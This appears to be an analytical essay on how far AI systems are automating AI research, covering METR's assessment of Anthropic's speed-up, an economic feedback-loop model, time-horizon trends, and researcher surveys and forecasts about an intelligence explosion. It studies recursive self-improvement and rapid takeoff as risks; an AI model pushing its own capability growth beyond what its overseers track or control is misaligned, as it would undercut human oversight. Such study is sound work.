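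The 3.1 figure counts running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to an improvement. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

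OpenAI sorted its agents' output by task to see what researchers were using them for, working from a list that Epoch AI had drawn up from published literature and brainstorming. In Epoch's ratings, AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, what to release and how to divide up the computers. Those choices may take few hours, but they determine whether the rest of the work is worth doing. Epoch presents its ratings as best guesses, but they agree with OpenAI's account of which jobs remain human.

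### How much faster the research goes

Estimates of the speed-up vary far more than estimates of AI's share of the work. Anthropic's staff told the company that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. In a broader survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But in a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, and afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about current productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

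Anthropic also reported that each of its engineers was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers do much more than write code, so this can't mean that they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated the gain in a researcher's output using several standard economic models, and every estimate was above a factor of two. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the gain could be much smaller.

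Companies have sometimes drawn stronger conclusions from such evidence than it supports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. The reviewers thought a staff survey was of little use as evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

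METR inspected Anthropic much more closely from August to October 2026, with access to internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and staff. It published its findings on November 5, and Globaia summarises them. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, since it could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

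This conflicts less than it seems to with Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, in which the company found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the gain, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is still less than two. METR also had results from newer models.

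METR's assessment is the best outside check so far, but it is hard to verify. It covers one company, and the 80% figure is a rough guess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

### Tests on real research problems

Outsiders can also test AI systems on a research problem. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. From interviews with two of them and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that each further 1% gain in speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at an assumed wage. As The Decoder reports, METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly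 optimized version. The same amount would pay for about a 4% improvement by people. The AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

The contest is a demanding test because people had already found the easy improvements. It also suits AI, because timing shows whether a change has worked, and most research can't be checked that way.

*Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws lessons from four attempts to have AI do research autonomously. Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in execution and in "taste", the judgment of what is worth pursuing, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but the weakness in taste fits the accounts of OpenAI and Epoch AI, in which people still decide which research is worth doing.

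### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how far the current feedback is from causing one. They looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computers. In the growth equation, this means a returns exponent p above 1.

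They treat the process as a loop with three links. Research effort improves the algorithms, better algorithms make the AI more capable, and a more capable AI adds to the research effort. They describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop. If the result is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates by itself.

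The first link has an elasticity of about 1. Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year, so developers needed a third of the computing power to reach the same ability. Research staff and computers for experiments had also roughly tripled each year.

For the second link, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's scores on more than fifty benchmarks into one number. They compared models trained with different amounts of computing power and found that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms should add about 4.5 points. If capability is defined as the exponential of the index, this corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. The choice of scale cancels out when the second link is multiplied by the third, so it doesn't affect the final answer.

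There is almost no data on the third link, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. One extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

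They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Even if the staff's fourfold estimate is right, that is only about 9% per point over those 16 points. This is below 15%, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

The margin is smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues used a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times, which covers all stages of training. The table applies their formula to both rates and to three estimates of how much AI has added to research. A loop strength above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

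| Gain in research over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength, algorithms 3× a year | Loop strength, algorithms 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination crosses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in engineers' productivity speeds up research as a whole by less, because research also needs computers. So "not yet" is the better reading of these numbers. But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the third link to be getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

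A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. By the same equations, if a company keeps adding people and computers at a steady rate, a loop strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. METR estimates that AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which would require a strength of only about 0.4, well short of what an explosion would take.

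Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a long explosion either. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much it improves that stage, training will still need at least half the original computing power, so progress would speed up and then slow down. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) treats an AI agent as a robot that helps pick apples, which stand for research improvements. The robot's early harvest may be a poor guide to how it will do when only the high apples, the harder improvements, are left.

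Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. An AI might become extremely good at optimizing code and other tasks where a program can check the answer, and so sustain the feedback loop of AI improving AI, without becoming much better at medicine or running a factory. Such a takeoff would produce spectacular benchmark gains but fall short of the vastly superhuman intelligence that singularitarians expected. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, though a narrow system might discover a way to make AI learn more efficiently in general.

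Two of the nine authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration very loose. They didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The paper isn't fully independent of METR's assessment of Anthropic, because both authors worked on that assessment too.

AI companies could fairly easily collect better numbers. Nobody outside them knows what share of a research budget goes to running AI models, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for this had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power to measure how well one can replace the other. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice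 the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

### Two steady curves

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much AI systems can do by themselves. METR gives AI agents tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate by task length. The time horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The best systems' horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours by April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days.

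An agent with a 17-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 17 hours, though it may finish the others in minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR also reports the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is always much shorter. The 80% horizon is more useful to anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can't reliably measure the most capable agents, where it would be most useful.

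If the doubling continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, about 170 hours, around the middle of 2027, and a working year in the autumn of 2028. Like Kurzweil's extrapolations, these dates depend on the curve staying exponential. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that it is a mistake to apply them to research at all, because research projects contain a lot of "dark matter" that doesn't fit into any neat list of tasks. On this view, people and AI will for now get further by working together than AI will by taking on longer and longer jobs. This is a fair warning about the dates, but if working together makes research faster, it will strengthen the feedback loop even if AI never works alone.

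The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen quite steadily, from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 14 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, at 166. The top score then rose eight points in two months, which would take about seven months at the usual rate. But this is a single jump, and Epoch sometimes revises earlier scores by a few points when it adds new models.

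METR found a clearer acceleration among Anthropic's own models. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other companies' models reduces the ratio to 1.4. This lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has been catching up, but it is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

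The index rose in a nearly straight line while research staff, experiments and computing power for training all multiplied several times over. As with Moore's law, each gain took more effort than the last. If AI also did more of the work each year, its growing contribution may have partly hidden the rising difficulty.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

Suppose AI takes over another tenth of AI research every six months and does its part almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed.

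| Time | Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 2.5 years | 50% | 2 times |
| 4 years | 80% | 5 times |
| 4.5 years | 90% | 10 times |
| 5 years | 100% | limited only by computers and training time |

For the first two and a half years, this looks like a mild, smooth improvement. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the last human jobs disappear, and someone with only the first half of the data would see no sign of it.

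But at another company, AI might take over the first half of the research on the same schedule and then stop at 60%, because it can't learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. That company's records would be identical for two and a half years, but its research would never go more than 2.5 times as fast. At a third company, AI might take over all the research, but each discovery would make the next so much harder that progress would slow down again. Researchers couldn't distinguish these companies using only data from before full automation.

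Christiano expected the gradual start, and it counts against the old picture of a program that becomes superhuman unnoticed in a basement. Later progress could still be abrupt.

METR's assessment also leaves open whether the doubling of Anthropic's pace is a one-time jump or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. A one-time jump would mean about two years of progress at the old rate in 2027. If it is a loop, Globaia reports that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives four to five years of progress in 2027. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

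### Asking researchers about an intelligence explosion

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2018) reports the first large survey to ask researchers directly whether AI could rapidly accelerate technological progress. The survey contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. One question asked how likely the following argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems did nearly all research and development, they would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast.

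Of those who answered, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". Half therefore gave the argument a roughly even chance or better.

AI Impacts repeated the question in later surveys. The 2022 survey received 738 responses, a response rate of about 17%, and the 2023 survey received 2,778 from researchers who had published in six conferences and journals, a rate of about 15%. The answers hardly changed, with slightly more than half of respondents giving the argument at least an even chance both times. This is surprising because the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey.

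A researcher could accept the whole argument and still reject hard takeoff, because the question assumes that AI already does nearly all research and allows up to five years for progress to become ten times as fast. Another question in the first survey, closer to hard takeoff, asked how likely machines were to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 10%, and a takeoff in months would be faster still.

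In each survey, at least 79% of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may be unusually interested in the subject. Expertise in machine learning also does not imply skill at forecasting. The surveys are best read as showing that the idea of an intelligence explosion is neither fringe nor settled among AI researchers.

Surveys of this kind provide little evidence of what researchers think now that they have worked with capable agents. The AI researchers Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to take over engineering before it could come up with ideas. That forecast has held up well. Most of the researchers also thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up their field.

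In August 2025, METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed by 2029, measured by the growth of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Fourteen months later, METR thought one company was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were three times. METR measured progress differently in this case, so its estimate doesn't show whether the forecasts were wrong, but both medians now look low.

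People close to the companies expect faster progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The six forecasters at the AI Futures Project published new estimates on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. All six now expect that during 2027 an AI will be able to do all the coding at an AI company and choose research directions as well as the company's best people. Assuming that nobody deliberately slows down, they see a chance of between 35% and 65% that an AI will match the best human experts at almost every intellectual task before 2028.

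These forecasts can change quickly because they rest on few measurements. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of the six had given less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR reported. Other writers suggested that one unusually large training run might explain much of METR's finding. If the real speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.
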